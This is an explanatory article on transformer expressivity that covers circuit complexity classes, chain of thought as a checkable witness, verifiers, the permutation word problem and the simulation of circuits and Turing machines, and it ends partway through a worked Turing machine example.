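# Chain of thought as a checkable witness in the theory of transformer expressivity

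## What one forward pass can compute, and what a witness is

Transformer expressivity is a branch of theoretical computer science that studies which problems a transformer can solve under the best possible setting of its parameters. Transformers are the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes expressivity from trainability, which is whether training would find that setting. It treats expressivity as a prerequisite for trainability, since training cannot reach a solution that no parameters express.

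Chain of thought is the practice of having a model write out intermediate steps before its answer. A transformer that must answer at once can carry out only a shallow, highly parallel computation. If it can write down intermediate results and read them back, it can solve much harder problems. The written results remain after the computation ends, so a second system can inspect them. When each step is simple, that system may be able to check a long computation that it could not have carried out itself.

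### Decoding steps and traces

A transformer operates on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or other symbols from a finite alphabet. An input layer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. Further layers then update these vectors. In each layer, an attention mechanism gives every position a weighted average of the vectors at other positions, with larger weights where two vectors match well. A small feed-forward network then transforms the result at each position separately. Each layer processes all positions at the same time, so transformers train quickly on parallel hardware.

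GPT, Claude and Gemini are decoder-only transformers, in which each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. After the last layer, the vector at the final position determines the next token. One pass from the input to a new token is called a decoding step. The model then appends the token to its input and runs again. The network has the same number of layers whether the input is ten tokens or ten thousand, so it is called a constant-depth transformer.

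Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, write one decoding step as a function f from strings to tokens, and a run of k steps as a recursion, in which the dot joins two strings end to end:

f^0(x) = x

f^(k+1)(x) = f^k(x) · f(f^k(x))

f^1(x) is the input with one token added, f^2(x) is the input with two, and so on. The tokens between the input and the final answer are the trace, the formal counterpart of a chain of thought. For yes-or-no problems, the model accepts x if the last token is a special "accept" symbol. Every evaluation of f passes through the same few layers, but each new token may depend on the one before it, so the longest chain of dependent operations grows with k, the number of tokens added.

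The recursion treats f as deterministic, although deployed systems often draw the next token at random. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that the forward pass is deterministic even then, and that randomness enters only when the system picks a token from the resulting distribution.

### Circuits and the classes built from them

A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of gates. It takes bits as input, each gate computes AND, OR or NOT of the values on its incoming wires, and one gate produces the output. The size of a circuit is its number of gates. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Depth measures parallel time because, with enough processors, all gates at the same level can be evaluated at the same time. Since a circuit has a fixed number of inputs, a problem with inputs of every length needs a family of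 circuits, one for each length n. "Polynomial" below means bounded by a fixed power of n.

| Class | What it takes to solve the problems in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Circuits of constant depth and polynomial size, with AND and OR gates of any number of inputs, and NOT gates | Adding two binary numbers |
| TC0 | The same, plus MAJORITY gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1 | Multiplying two binary numbers |
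| NC1 | Circuits of polynomial size whose depth grows like log n, with at most two inputs per gate | Evaluating a formula such as (0 ∧ ¬1) ∨ (¬0 ∧ 1) |
| L | A Turing machine, the standard abstract computer, with working memory that grows like log n | Deciding whether a path joins two nodes of an undirected graph |
| P | A deterministic Turing machine that runs in polynomial time | Computing the output of a given circuit on a given input |
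| NP | A polynomial-time machine that confirms each "yes" with the help of a short extra string | Deciding whether some assignment makes a logical formula true |

Even a shallow circuit can add two binary numbers. A carry reaches a given column exactly when some column to its right holds two 1s and every column in between holds at least one 1. That condition is a large OR of large ANDs, so the circuit can test it for all columns at once instead of passing the carry from right to left.

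Each class in the table contains the one above it. Only the first inclusion has been proved strict, by Furst, Saxe and Sipser, who showed in 1984 that no AC0 circuit family computes MAJORITY. Complexity theorists believe the other inclusions are strict too, but have no proof. Kolaitis and Sengupta state that whether TC0 = P is still open, and so is whether TC0 = NP. Results showing that a transformer cannot solve a problem therefore usually come with a condition such as "unless TC0 = NC1". The usual argument picks a problem that is complete for the larger class, meaning that every problem in the class can be translated into it with little computation. If a TC0 circuit family solved one NC1-complete problem, TC0 would equal NC1.

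Evaluating Boolean formulas is NC1-complete. Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, uses this problem to show that the limits of transformers affect tasks close to everyday ones. A transformer can check in one pass whether a formula's brackets match, but it cannot evaluate formulas of every length in one pass unless TC0 = NC1.

### Why a single forward pass stays inside TC0

The upper bound comes from Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*. They consider a transformer with d layers in which every intermediate value fits into c·log n bits, for some constant c and an input of n tokens, and build a threshold circuit that reproduces it layer by layer. (A threshold gate tests whether at least, or at most, k of its inputs are 1. These gates and MAJORITY gates define the same class.)

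Most operations in a transformer layer have short inputs, so a lookup table can compute them. A string of c·log n bits has only n^c possible values, so a circuit of depth 3 and polynomial size can compute any function of it. The circuit has a row of NOT gates, then one AND gate for each possible value, then one OR gate for each output bit.

The exception is attention, which adds up contributions from all n positions. Here the circuit has to count, and AC0 circuits cannot count far enough. Threshold gates can: one gate for each k, all working side by side, tell how many of n bits are 1, and a constant number of further levels turns such counts into the sum of n numbers. Call the depth of this adding circuit s. One transformer layer then needs five stages:

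1. a lookup for how well each pair of positions matches (depth 3)
2. a sum of these scores, to normalise the weights (depth s)
3. a lookup that multiplies each vector by its weight (depth 3)
4. a sum of the weighted vectors (depth s)
5. a lookup for the rest of the layer, including the feed-forward network (depth 3)

Each layer therefore adds 9 + 2s to the depth, and the input layer adds 3, so the whole circuit has depth 3 + (9 + 2s)d. This depth doesn't depend on n, so a longer input makes the circuit wider but not deeper, as the definition of TC0 requires.

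Transformers scale because they are so parallel, and Merrill and Sabharwal conjecture that any equally parallel architecture will have similar limits. They also note that their formal setup excludes decoders that condition on their own earlier output, as happens in chain of thought.

### What the assumptions do

Precision matters most, because if every number had a fixed count of bits, an attention weight of 1/n would round to zero once n was large enough, and the network could no longer average over its whole input. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, prove that such a transformer can compute only functions in AC0, so it cannot decide whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. The usual compromise is logarithmic precision, which gives enough bits to number the positions (20 for a million tokens) and to average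 over them, but not enough to pack the entire input into one vector. Real hardware uses a fixed number of bits, so the TC0 bound, if anything, overestimates what real models can compute on very long inputs.

More bits of precision would not help much either. Chiang shows that softmax attention, the kind used in practice, stays inside TC0 even when the number of bits grows polynomially with n.

A weakness of these proofs is that they assume the network adds n numbers exactly and rounds once at the end. Practical arithmetic rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. Li and colleagues recover the TC0 bound under step-by-step rounding for fixed-point numbers, but leave the floating-point case at logarithmic precision open. Chiang avoids the issue by bounding the error of the final output without specifying how the rounding happens. The TC0 bound holds again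 if that error is at most 2^(-poly(n)).

The complexity class also depends on the kind of attention. Theorists often replace softmax with "hard" attention, in which each position attends only to the position with the highest score. If ties go to a single position, one pass of an encoder (a transformer without the mask on later positions) stays in AC0, according to the results Kolaitis and Sengupta collect. If tied positions share the weight equally, the network can average and count, and the bound is TC0, as it is for softmax at logarithmic precision.

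A circuit family is uniform if one simple procedure can print the circuit for any given input length n. Without this condition, each length may have its own hand-picked circuit, and the circuits can encode answers that no algorithm could compute. Merrill and Sabharwal give the standard example, in which the circuit for length n outputs 1 if the n-th Turing machine halts. Each circuit is trivial, yet the family solves an undecidable problem. Their 2022 proof uses a procedure with logarithmic memory. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) and Chiang's paper tighten this to procedures that answer questions about the circuit in logarithmic time. Comparing the result with P or NP makes sense only if the family is uniform.

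All these limits concern exact solutions for inputs of unbounded length. A transformer may still solve every short case of a hard problem, or most of the long ones. How soon the limits matter in practice is an empirical question. Strobl and colleagues cite one experiment in which transformers failed to learn the odd-or-even problem on strings of only 2 to 50 symbols, though failing to learn a problem is weaker evidence than a proof that no parameters would solve it.

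### Witnesses and verifiers

Finding a divisor of 8,051 between 2 and 90 takes a while by hand, but someone given the number 83 can quickly confirm that it works by calculating 83 × 97 = 8,051. The number 83 is a witness (also called a certificate), a string that comes with an input and lets a verifier confirm a claim about it. For numbers of many hundreds of digits, the gap in difficulty between finding a divisor and checking one is much larger. No published algorithm for ordinary computers finds divisors in polynomial time, while checking one still takes a single multiplication, which is in TC0.

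NP is the class of problems that have a polynomial-time verifier such that every input with the answer "yes" has a polynomial-length witness that the verifier accepts, and no input with the answer "no" has one.

That definition requires a verifier to be complete, meaning that it accepts everything correct, and sound, meaning that it accepts nothing faulty. (This sense of "complete" is unrelated to NC1-completeness.) Suppose a verifier multiplies only the last digits. Given 23 × 57 as a factorisation of 8,051, it computes 3 × 7 = 21 and accepts because 21 and 8,051 both end in 1. The full product is 1,311, so the verifier is unsound. Another verifier accepts only divisors that pass the division and appear in a list of primes below 50. It never accepts a wrong divisor, but it rejects 83, which divides 8,051, so it is sound but incomplete. Even when a verifier is both sound and complete, its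 rejection of one witness doesn't show that no valid witness exists. For example, it would reject 81 as a divisor of 8,051 but accept 83.

With a chain of thought, a generator writes the trace and a verifier accepts or rejects it. Soundness means that the verifier accepts no faulty trace, and completeness means that it accepts every correct one. The textbook verifier runs in polynomial time, so for a problem in P it can compute the answer itself and needs no witness. A trace is useful as a witness only to a verifier with less power than the generator, such as a shallow circuit, a smaller model or a person with limited time. Transformers suit this arrangement well because polynomially many decoding steps are enough to solve every problem in P, while one forward pass can check all the tokens of a finished trace in parallel.

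### Checking the steps or checking the answer

If the task is instead to find the smallest divisor of 8,051 greater than 1, a generator might try each number in turn and write a line for each: 2 leaves remainder 1, 3 leaves 2, 4 leaves 3, until 83 leaves 0. The trace has 82 lines, and the final answer is 83.

An answer check tests the final answer and ignores the trace. Here, it could divide 8,051 by 83. This takes one division, but it is not sound for the new question, because 97 would also pass. A step check tests whether a line follows from the input and the earlier lines. In this trace, it checks that the remainder is right and that the divisor is one larger than in the line before. Without the second condition, a generator could skip the line for 83, continue to 97, and reach a false conclusion even though every line is true. If all 82 lines pass, 83 is the smallest divisor, and establishing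 this requires no insight into factoring.

The two checks can also disagree about a correct answer. If the line for 7 gives the remainder as 3 instead of 1 and everything else is correct, the answer check accepts 83 but the step check rejects the trace. The answer check's verdict is more useful when the goal is the right number, and the step check's is more useful when the goal is a reliable derivation.

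An n-bit number can require around 2^(n/2) trial divisions. A trace must be at least as long as the work it records, so no trace of polynomial length can record this method for large inputs. The witness 83 is short because it omits the search that found it.

### The idea from 2019 to 2026

Researchers knew that feeding a transformer's outputs back into it changes what it can compute before a Google team introduced chain-of-thought prompting in 2022. In *Attention is Turing Complete* (2021), Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic proved that a transformer with a fixed number of parameters, run in a loop on its own output, can simulate any Turing machine, a result they first presented at a conference in 2019. The proof needs hard attention and rational numbers of arbitrary precision, and the paper shows that the result fails when precision is fixed. It left open how much of the loop's power would remain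 under realistic assumptions.

In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared answering directly with writing out a chain of thought on the same tasks. For arithmetic expressions and systems of linear equations, both modulo a prime, they proved that no constant-depth transformer of polynomial size and logarithmic precision can give the answer directly at every input length, unless TC0 = NC1. However, a constant-size transformer can write out the ordinary worked solution, with five layers for arithmetic and four for equations. They explain that generating tokens in a loop raises the network's "effective depth" in proportion to the number of tokens it writes. In their experiments, which also covered two classic dynamic-programming problems, models that had to answer directly mostly stayed below 60 per cent accuracy, while models trained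 on worked solutions learned the tasks.

In October 2023, Merrill and Sabharwal treated the number of steps as a resource, like time or memory. A logarithmic number of steps adds little, since such transformers stay within L, and they could name no concrete problem that the extra steps help with. A number of steps proportional to the input length is enough to recognise every regular language, meaning every language that a machine with finite memory can recognise. A polynomial number of steps gives exactly P. The positive results assume an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified normalisation step.

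Li and colleagues followed in 2024 with a construction at constant precision, in which T decoding steps can simulate any circuit with T gates. Their model allows a different network for each input length, so it captures a non-uniform version of P. But its gain over a single pass is proven, because a single pass at constant precision is confined to AC0, which is provably weaker. At logarithmic precision, the gain still depends on the unproved belief that TC0 is smaller than the class of problems polynomial-size circuits can solve. They also sharpened the result on short traces. If a trace has only logarithmically many tokens, there are polynomially many possible traces, so a shallow circuit can try them all at once and keep the one consistent with the model.

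These results all concern what some setting of the parameters can do. Researchers caution in Quanta Magazine's *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute* that proving a solution exists does not mean a model will learn it in training. In their August 2026 survey, Kolaitis and Sengupta still list the link between the formal results and the behaviour of trained models as a central challenge. They also report that a 2026 paper by Jiang and colleagues removed the two assumptions that made the 2019 theorem look unrealistic, by showing that a transformer with softmax attention and logarithmic precision can simulate any Turing machine if there is no limit on how many tokens it may write.

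## Permutation products and Boolean circuits: traces that record one value per step

In the word problem for permutations of five objects, the task is to find the order of the objects after n given shuffles. *Sequential-Parallel Duality in Prefix Scannable Models* (2025) describes it as the formal version of the game where a player tracks cups as they change places.

Each shuffle corresponds to a string of five digits. In 23451, position 1 receives the object from position 2, position 2 receives the object from position 3, and so on, until position 5 receives the object from position 1. Five objects have 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orders, so there are 120 shuffles, and the set of them is called S5. Two shuffles in a row have the same effect as a single shuffle, called their product. The problem is to find the product of all n shuffles. The yes-or-no version is to decide whether that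 product is 12345, the shuffle that leaves everything in place.

A circuit can multiply neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on until one product remains after about log n rounds. Each round has constant depth, so the problem is in NC1. Barrington proved in 1986 that the problem is also NC1-complete, by translating Boolean circuits into lists of shuffles. The product of the list moves all five objects round in one cycle if the circuit outputs true, and leaves them in the order 12345 if it outputs false.

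The hard part is expressing "A and B". The construction uses the cycles α = 23451 and β = 31524 and their inverses, 51234 and 24153, in the order α, β, inverse of α, inverse of β. If A is false, α and its inverse both become the identity, 12345, and β and its inverse cancel out. If B is false, the roles of α and β are swapped. If both statements are true, the product is 41532, which is again a single cycle through all five objects, so it can be used in the next "and". Each level of "and" makes the list about four times longer, so a circuit of depth log n yields a list of polynomial length. With four objects, repeated combinations of this kind eventually produce only the identity, and the word problem is in TC0.

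At logarithmic precision, therefore, no constant-depth transformer can compute the product in one pass for every n unless TC0 = NC1. At constant precision, the same limit holds without any unproved assumption. If every 0 in a string is replaced with 12345 and every 1 with 21345, the product is 21345 exactly when the number of 1s is odd, which AC0 circuits cannot decide.

### One wrong product

A generator can avoid the difficulty by writing down every running product. If the shuffles are g1, g2, ... and the products are p1, p2, ..., the generator gets p4 by taking the digits of p3 in the order g4 lists. A table with 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries covers every possible step, however long the list is.

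In the example below, the third shuffle swaps positions 2 and 3 and also positions 4 and 5. The faulty generator swaps only positions 2 and 3 and then continues without another mistake.

| Step | Shuffle | Correct product | Faulty trace | Step check on the faulty trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21345 | 21345 | 21345 | passes |
| 2 | 23451 | 13452 | 13452 | passes |
| 3 | 13254 | 14325 | 14352 | fails |
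| 4 | 51234 | 51432 | 21435 | passes |
| 5 | 42315 | 31452 | 31425 | passes |
| 6 | 15342 | 32451 | 35421 | passes |

Five of the six checks pass, but the final answer is wrong. From step 3 onwards, objects 2 and 5 are in each other's places, and no later shuffle can repair this, because a shuffle never turns two different orders into the same one. A single wrong step in a product of permutations therefore always makes the final answer wrong. In some other computations, a later step can correct an error. For example, if a trace records whether a 1 has occurred yet, an early error disappears at the next 1.

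Suppose instead that the generator writes 14352 on the third line but correct products everywhere else. Two checks fail, because the third line does not follow from the second and the fourth does not follow from the third, but the final answer is still right. The number of failed checks is therefore a poor guide to whether the answer is right. A sound verifier must check every line, since one that checks a single random line would find the error in the table only one time in six.

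An AC0 circuit can check every line of the trace. Each check reads two neighbouring products and one shuffle, and no check depends on another, so the circuit can do them all at once and combine the results with one large AND. Without the trace, a verifier testing whether the product is 32451 would have to solve the word problem itself, because appending the inverse of 32451 to the list turns the test into whether the result is 12345. No AC0 circuit family can find the product, so checking the trace is provably easier than solving the problem.

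### How attention finds the right input

The word problem is a special case of running a finite automaton, the kind of machine that recognises a regular language. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states and reads its input one symbol at a time, using a table to look up the next state from the current state and the symbol. In the word problem, the states are the 120 orders and the symbols are the 120 shuffles.

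Merrill and Sabharwal show in Theorem 1 that, for any regular language, some transformer can decide in n + 1 decoding steps whether an input of length n belongs to it. The transformer writes the automaton's states in order, then a token that accepts or rejects. Looking up each transition is easy because a feed-forward network can store any finite table, and the previous state is easy to get because it is the latest token. The hard part is finding the right input symbol, which lies about n positions back, because n varies between inputs.

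The solution is to have the network count positions. A marker stands at the start of the text. Each input symbol spreads its attention evenly over everything to its left, where the marker has value 1 and every other token has value 0. The fourth symbol has four tokens to its left, including the marker, so it obtains 1/4. Each state token does the same, but attends only to the marker and the earlier state tokens. In the example above, the token for p3 attends to the marker, the starting state, p1 and p2, so it also obtains 1/4. It must then find the input symbol with the same fraction, which is g4.

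Ordinary attention scores are products, and a larger number can give a larger product without being a better match. Merrill and Sabharwal avoid this with a device they call the layer-norm hash. It uses the network's normalisation step to turn each number into a vector of length 1:

φ(x, 1) = (x, 1, −x, −1) / √(2x² + 2)

The product of two such vectors is 1 if the two numbers are equal and less than 1 otherwise. For the fraction 1/4, the scores against the third, fourth and fifth symbols are about 0.997, 1 and 0.999. The proof assumes hard attention, for which any margin between scores is enough. The margin shrinks quickly at later positions, and between neighbouring symbols near position 1,000 it is around 5 × 10⁻¹³. Logarithmic precision can still represent this in principle, but softmax attention would have to magnify it enormously. The construction also needs a network that can normalise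 a selected part of its internal vector instead of the whole vector. It doesn't need positional encodings, the vectors that normally tell a transformer where each token stands.

Checking a step requires none of this machinery. The checker only has to look up the previous state, the next symbol and the new state in the automaton's table. If every line passes, the trace establishes what this automaton does with this input, but not whether the automaton recognises the intended language.

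### One gate per token

Li and colleagues move from automata to arbitrary circuits, still at constant precision. Such transformers are limited to AC0 when they have no trace or only one of logarithmic length, for a reason closely related to the permutation problem. A constant-precision network adds numbers one at a time and rounds after each addition, so the running total behaves like an automaton whose states are the finitely many numbers the network can represent.

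In this automaton, if one total is at least as large as another, it remains so after the same number is added to both. Repeating the same additions therefore moves the total in one direction until it stops changing. The total can never alternate between two values, as a machine must do to tell odd from even, or cycle, as the objects in a shuffle do. A classical theorem places every automaton of this non-cycling kind in AC0.

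With a trace of T tokens, a transformer can overcome this limit and evaluate any circuit with T gates. Two layers are enough, with an embedding size (the number of entries in each internal vector) of O(log n). The transformer writes one gate's value per token, after the values of the gates it depends on. The circuit below outputs 1 if exactly one of its two input bits, x1 and x2, is 1. The last column gives the trace for x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.

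| Token | Gate | Values it needs | Value written |
|---|---|---|---|
| x3 | NOT | x1 | 0 |
| x4 | NOT | x2 | 1 |
| x5 | AND | x1, x2 | 0 |
| x6 | AND | x3, x4 | 0 |
| x7 | NOT | x5 | 1 |
| x8 | NOT | x6 | 1 |
| x9 | AND | x7, x8 | 1 |

The transformer stores the wiring in its positional encodings. The vector for position 8 contains the number 8 in binary, the type of the next gate (AND) and the numbers of that gate's inputs (7 and 8). These addresses have about log n bits, which is why the embedding has to grow. To write x9, the first attention layer fetches the value of x7 and the second fetches the value of x8. The last feed-forward network then computes

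relu(1 − a − c) + relu(a + b + c − 2)

where a and b are the two values, c is 0 for NOT and 1 for AND, and relu(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. For NOT, the formula reduces to 1 − a. For AND, it gives 1 only if both a and b are 1. The output becomes the next token, and the process repeats for the next gate.

Li and colleagues use overflow to let a network fetch exactly one value with a constant number of bits of precision, even though telling polynomially many positions apart seems to require more. Let B be the largest number the network can represent, with totals beyond B or −B cut back to those limits. To compare two addresses, the attention score starts at 0 and is updated for each bit in turn. It gains B if the bits agree and loses B if they differ, and then loses B in either case. If all bits agree, the score returns to 0 after each one. After a single disagreement it is −B,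 and it returns to −B after every later bit. The exponential in softmax turns 0 into 1 and −B into a number so small that it rounds to 0, so all the attention goes to one position. The argument depends on cutting totals back to B or −B, because overflow under the usual floating-point standard would produce infinity instead.

Each new token passes through only two layers, but the circuit can be as deep as its number of gates allows. As Li and colleagues put it, writing a value and reading it back as a new token resets its depth to zero. Since an automaton reading n symbols corresponds to a circuit of size proportional to n, their theorem also covers the word problem, with a trace of linear length.

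To check one step, a verifier reads at most three bits: the written value and the one or two earlier values the gate depends on. It also needs the gate's type and wiring, which are in neither the trace nor the input. A reader who sees only the input 1, 0 and the trace 0100111 cannot tell whether the fifth bit is right. Given the circuit, an AC0 verifier can check all T gates at once, even if the problem is among the hardest in P.

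Larger embeddings allow more computation per token. Li and colleagues show that if the embedding size may grow polynomially, T steps match a circuit of about T components, each of which is an AC0 circuit (at constant precision) or a TC0 circuit (at logarithmic precision). Such a trace can be shorter, but checking each token then means redoing much more computation.

### Why the result is P/poly and not P

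P/poly, the non-uniform version of P, is the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve, with no condition on where the circuits come from. It contains all of P and some undecidable problems. Li and colleagues prove that constant-precision transformers with logarithmic embedding size can solve exactly the problems in P/poly when given polynomially many steps.

The construction inherits this freedom because the positional encodings hold the circuit. For inputs of length 100 they hold one circuit, and for length 101 they may hold an entirely different one. Li and colleagues get back to P by requiring a Turing machine to produce the parameters from the input length. A uniform family of circuits of size O(T²) can simulate T steps of a Turing machine, so the transformer can still solve everything in P. It can solve nothing more, because a computer can run the transformer itself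 in polynomial time. (Merrill and Sabharwal reach P more directly, with a trace that records the Turing machine's own steps.)

Li and colleagues defend the looser definition on practical grounds. Developers often use larger models for longer inputs, and GPT-style models with a learned vector for every position need more parameters as the maximum length grows. They concede that such a model cannot learn the vector for a position that never occurred in training.

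Under the loose definition, a flawless trace proves only that the generator evaluated a particular circuit correctly. If somebody supplies the wrong circuit for length 101, every step will pass the check, but the answer may still be wrong. With a uniform construction, a person has to trust only a single program, which they can inspect once for all lengths.

### What small trained models learned

In 2024, Li and colleagues also tested whether small transformers learn to use such traces. They trained models from scratch on four tasks, with a separate run for each input length. The models varied in depth between runs, but all had an embedding size of 512 and eight attention heads. They used 16-bit arithmetic and trained for up to a million steps on fresh batches of 64 examples.

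| Task | Question | Contents of the trace | Difficulty for parallel computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | What is the sum of the inputs modulo 7 (or modulo 2)? | Running sums | In TC0 |
| Permutation composition | What is the product of these permutations of five objects? | Running products | NC1-complete |
| Iterated squaring | What remains after squaring r repeatedly, modulo a prime p? (Both are below 1,000.) | Each successive square, modulo p | Believed hard for suitable large moduli |
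| Circuit value | What does the last gate of this circuit output? | For each gate, its type, its input values and its own value | P-complete |

A trace could help because it lets the model carry out more steps in sequence, or because it gives the model more labels to learn from. To separate the two, Li and colleagues compared three conditions. In the first, the model learned only from final answers. In the second, called "hint", it also had to predict the running value at each input position, but never read those values. In the third, it learned from the same intermediate labels but wrote the values out as a trace, using the earlier entries to produce the next one.

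On permutation composition, models without a trace mostly stayed at about 20 per cent accuracy per digit, the rate expected from guessing among five digits. Models trained with hints did not solve the task either, but models with a trace did once their depth passed a small threshold. With a trace, a single layer was enough for iterated squaring. On the circuit value problem, the trace again beat hints, with the largest gains in shallow networks. Hints beat training on final answers alone on every task, so the extra labels were useful, but they could not replace the feedback.

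Modular addition served as the control, since a transformer can in theory solve it in one pass. Shallow models with hints handled it well at moderate lengths, and one layer was enough for addition modulo 2. Li and colleagues point out that this success does not contradict the AC0 limit, because 16 bits of precision are enough for sequences this short. The trace still helped on longer inputs.

Models with traces were scored as correct only if they predicted every token in the trace, given the correct tokens before each one. If a model always chooses its most likely token, this is the same as writing the entire trace on its own without a mistake. A model that made a mistake in the trace but still reached the right answer would have scored nothing.

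The iterated squaring result is weaker evidence about sequential computation than the other two. Cryptographers believe that parallel hardware cannot speed up the task if the modulus is a suitable product of two large primes. If the modulus is a known prime, reducing the exponent first shortens the computation. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their version does not meet the conditions of the cryptographic assumption.

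The circuit value task fills the gap left by the theoretical construction because its input contains the circuit. Using only the text, a verifier can compare the gate type with the input, find the gate's two input values in earlier lines, and recompute the output.

### Later experiments

*Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest later test. The test used three sets of 60 elements, each with its own multiplication rule. One is addition modulo 60. Another combines rearrangements of four objects with addition modulo 5. The third, A5, consists of half the permutations in S5 and is the only one whose word problem is NC1-complete. A GPT-2-like model with a trace reached near-perfect accuracy on all three, on sequences whose length was up to 100 times its number of layers. Standard transformers without a trace failed at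 longer lengths, as did looped and recurrent variants. They failed even on the second set, whose word problem is in TC0. A trace can therefore make a problem learnable when expressivity is not the obstacle.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for the lookup table inside the trained network. Each product results from exactly 60 pairs of previous state and next input, one in each row and column of the multiplication table. They could assign 90 per cent of the neurons they classified in the last feed-forward layer to a particular resulting state. Around 15 per cent of that layer's neurons responded to exactly the 60 pairs that produce a given state. Replacing internal activations with those from a different prompt had the largest effect in the late feed-forward layers and little effect in the attention heads. This is good evidence that the written step and the computed step coincide in these models,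 at least on this task.

Models that write no trace can still track the product of a short sequence of permutations. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) found that such models consistently learn one of two methods. One resembles the pairwise multiplication that puts the problem in NC1. The other first works out whether the permutation is odd or even, which rules out half the answers, and then finishes by the pairwise method. Both methods need more layers as the sequence grows, so a network of fixed depth fails when the sequence is long enough.

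Researchers have also tried to obtain the extra depth without writing anything. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) trains two-layer networks on S5 and adds a component that feeds internal information back into the model. When trained on another model's internal states, this variant does far better than a standard transformer, even one trained eight times longer, but it fails on sequences longer than those it was trained on. Each step passes on a vector instead of a written product, so an outside verifier could not check the steps against the lookup table for S5.

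The most serious reservation about all these results concerns inputs longer than those in training. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) study which traces a transformer can learn from short examples and then continue correctly at greater lengths. They prove that, under an idealised model of learning that favours simple solutions, with a fixed alphabet and standard positional encodings, this length generalisation is guaranteed only for problems in TC0. For any problem outside TC0, including the S5 word problem if TC0 ≠ NC1, generalisation fails for infinitely many training lengths under some schedule of increasing test lengths. In their experiments, transformers trained from scratch on traces for parity, Boolean formulas and permutations did not generalise to longer inputs.

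This is consistent with Theorem 1, which says only that suitable parameters exist. Fetching the right input symbol is a likely weak point, since retrieval by position is one of the two operations Kraus and colleagues blame (the other is copying arbitrary strings). Their remedy is to attach a unique label to each item and repeat the label in the trace, so that the model can match labels instead of counting positions. The number of labels must then grow with the input. Labels would also help a verifier, because each line would include the label of the input it uses.

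### How short a trace can be

Writing all n products takes many steps when n is large, but Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, prove that a much shorter trace is impossible in one model of transformers. The model uses hard attention, so each head attends to exactly one position. The number of layers and heads is fixed, but there are few other limits. Each input length may have its own transformer, the feed-forward networks may compute any function, and both the internal vectors and the set of symbols used in the trace may grow with the input length.

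The result is not obvious even for parity, which is whether a string has an odd number of 1s. A head attends to only one position, but that position can depend on the whole input. For example, one head can determine whether a string contains a 0 by attending to a 0 if there is one.

The proof starts by fixing some of the input bits so that the attention heads attend to them. Amiri and colleagues show that fixing a small fraction of the bits is enough. Every internal value then depends on at most c of the bits still free, where c does not grow with the length of the input. With H heads in each of L layers, fixing another c · H · L bits for each token of the trace determines every token. If the trace is much shorter than the input, most of the bits are still free, yet none of them can affect the answer. This is a contradiction for parity, because flipping any bit changes the answer. The trace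 must therefore be at least a constant fraction of the input's length.

By the same argument, a transformer of this kind needs no trace for a regular language in AC0, but needs a trace of at least linear length for any other regular language. The S5 word problem is outside AC0, so the list of running products is as short as possible, up to a constant factor.

Amiri and colleagues obtain similar bounds for other tasks. Multiplying two N-digit binary numbers needs a trace of at least linear length. They construct one of length N log N based on the Fourier transform, compared with about N² steps for the method taught in schools. Finding the median of N numbers takes a trace of linear length. Deciding whether a path connects two nodes of a directed graph needs a trace whose length grows in proportion to the number of edges times the logarithm of the number of nodes, and a trace that records a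 breadth-first search achieves this.

These are worst-case bounds, and they depend on the type of attention. At logarithmic precision, a transformer can compute parity in a single pass, so in theory it needs no trace. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether any of these tasks has a short trace that is both expressible in some such model and learnable in practice. Their experiments suggest that traces can be shortened only slightly and still be learned. They trained transformers on parity at lengths of up to 500, keeping only every k-th entry of the trace, and training succeeded up to about k = 3. They also report that the large reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini write traces of at least linear length on parity and multiplication.

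Leaving out entries also shifts work to the verifier. If a trace for the permutation problem records only every third product, the verifier has to combine one product with three shuffles to check each step. It can do this with three successive lookups in the table of 14,400 entries, or with one lookup in a table of 120⁴ (about 207 million) entries. A failed check then shows only that the error is somewhere in those three multiplications.

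## Simulating a Turing machine: two ways to write down the same run

A Turing machine is a finite automaton with a tape, an unlimited row of cells that each hold one symbol, and a head positioned on one of the cells. At every step, the machine looks up its state and the symbol under the head in a finite table of rules. The matching rule gives a new state, a symbol to write, and whether the head moves one cell left or right. The machine can return to a cell long after it last wrote there, so a trace of its run has to keep old symbols recoverable.

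Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer can write such a trace with one token per machine step. Their Theorem 2 covers every Turing machine whose running time t(n) is at most polynomial in the input length n. The transformer takes t(n) decoding steps to simulate the machine, plus one for each output symbol. The same transformer works for all input lengths, unlike in the circuit construction of Li and colleagues.

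### A counter that counts twice

The machine in this example adds 1 to a binary number twice, going from 1011 (eleven) to 1100 (twelve) to 1101 (thirteen). The number occupies cells 1 to 4, all other cells are blank, and the head starts on cell 4. The machine has four states:

- In "carry 1", it turns a 1 into a 0 and moves left. It turns a 0 or a blank into a 1, moves right and switches to "return".
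- In "return", it moves right and leaves the digits as they are. At the first blank, it moves left and switches to "carry 2".
- "Carry 2" works like "carry 1", except that the machine halts after writing a 1.
- In "halt", it does nothing more.

| Step | Head on cell | Symbol read | Token (new state, symbol written, move) | Tape afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | carry 1, 0, left | 1010 |
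| 2 | 3 | 1 | carry 1, 0, left | 1000 |
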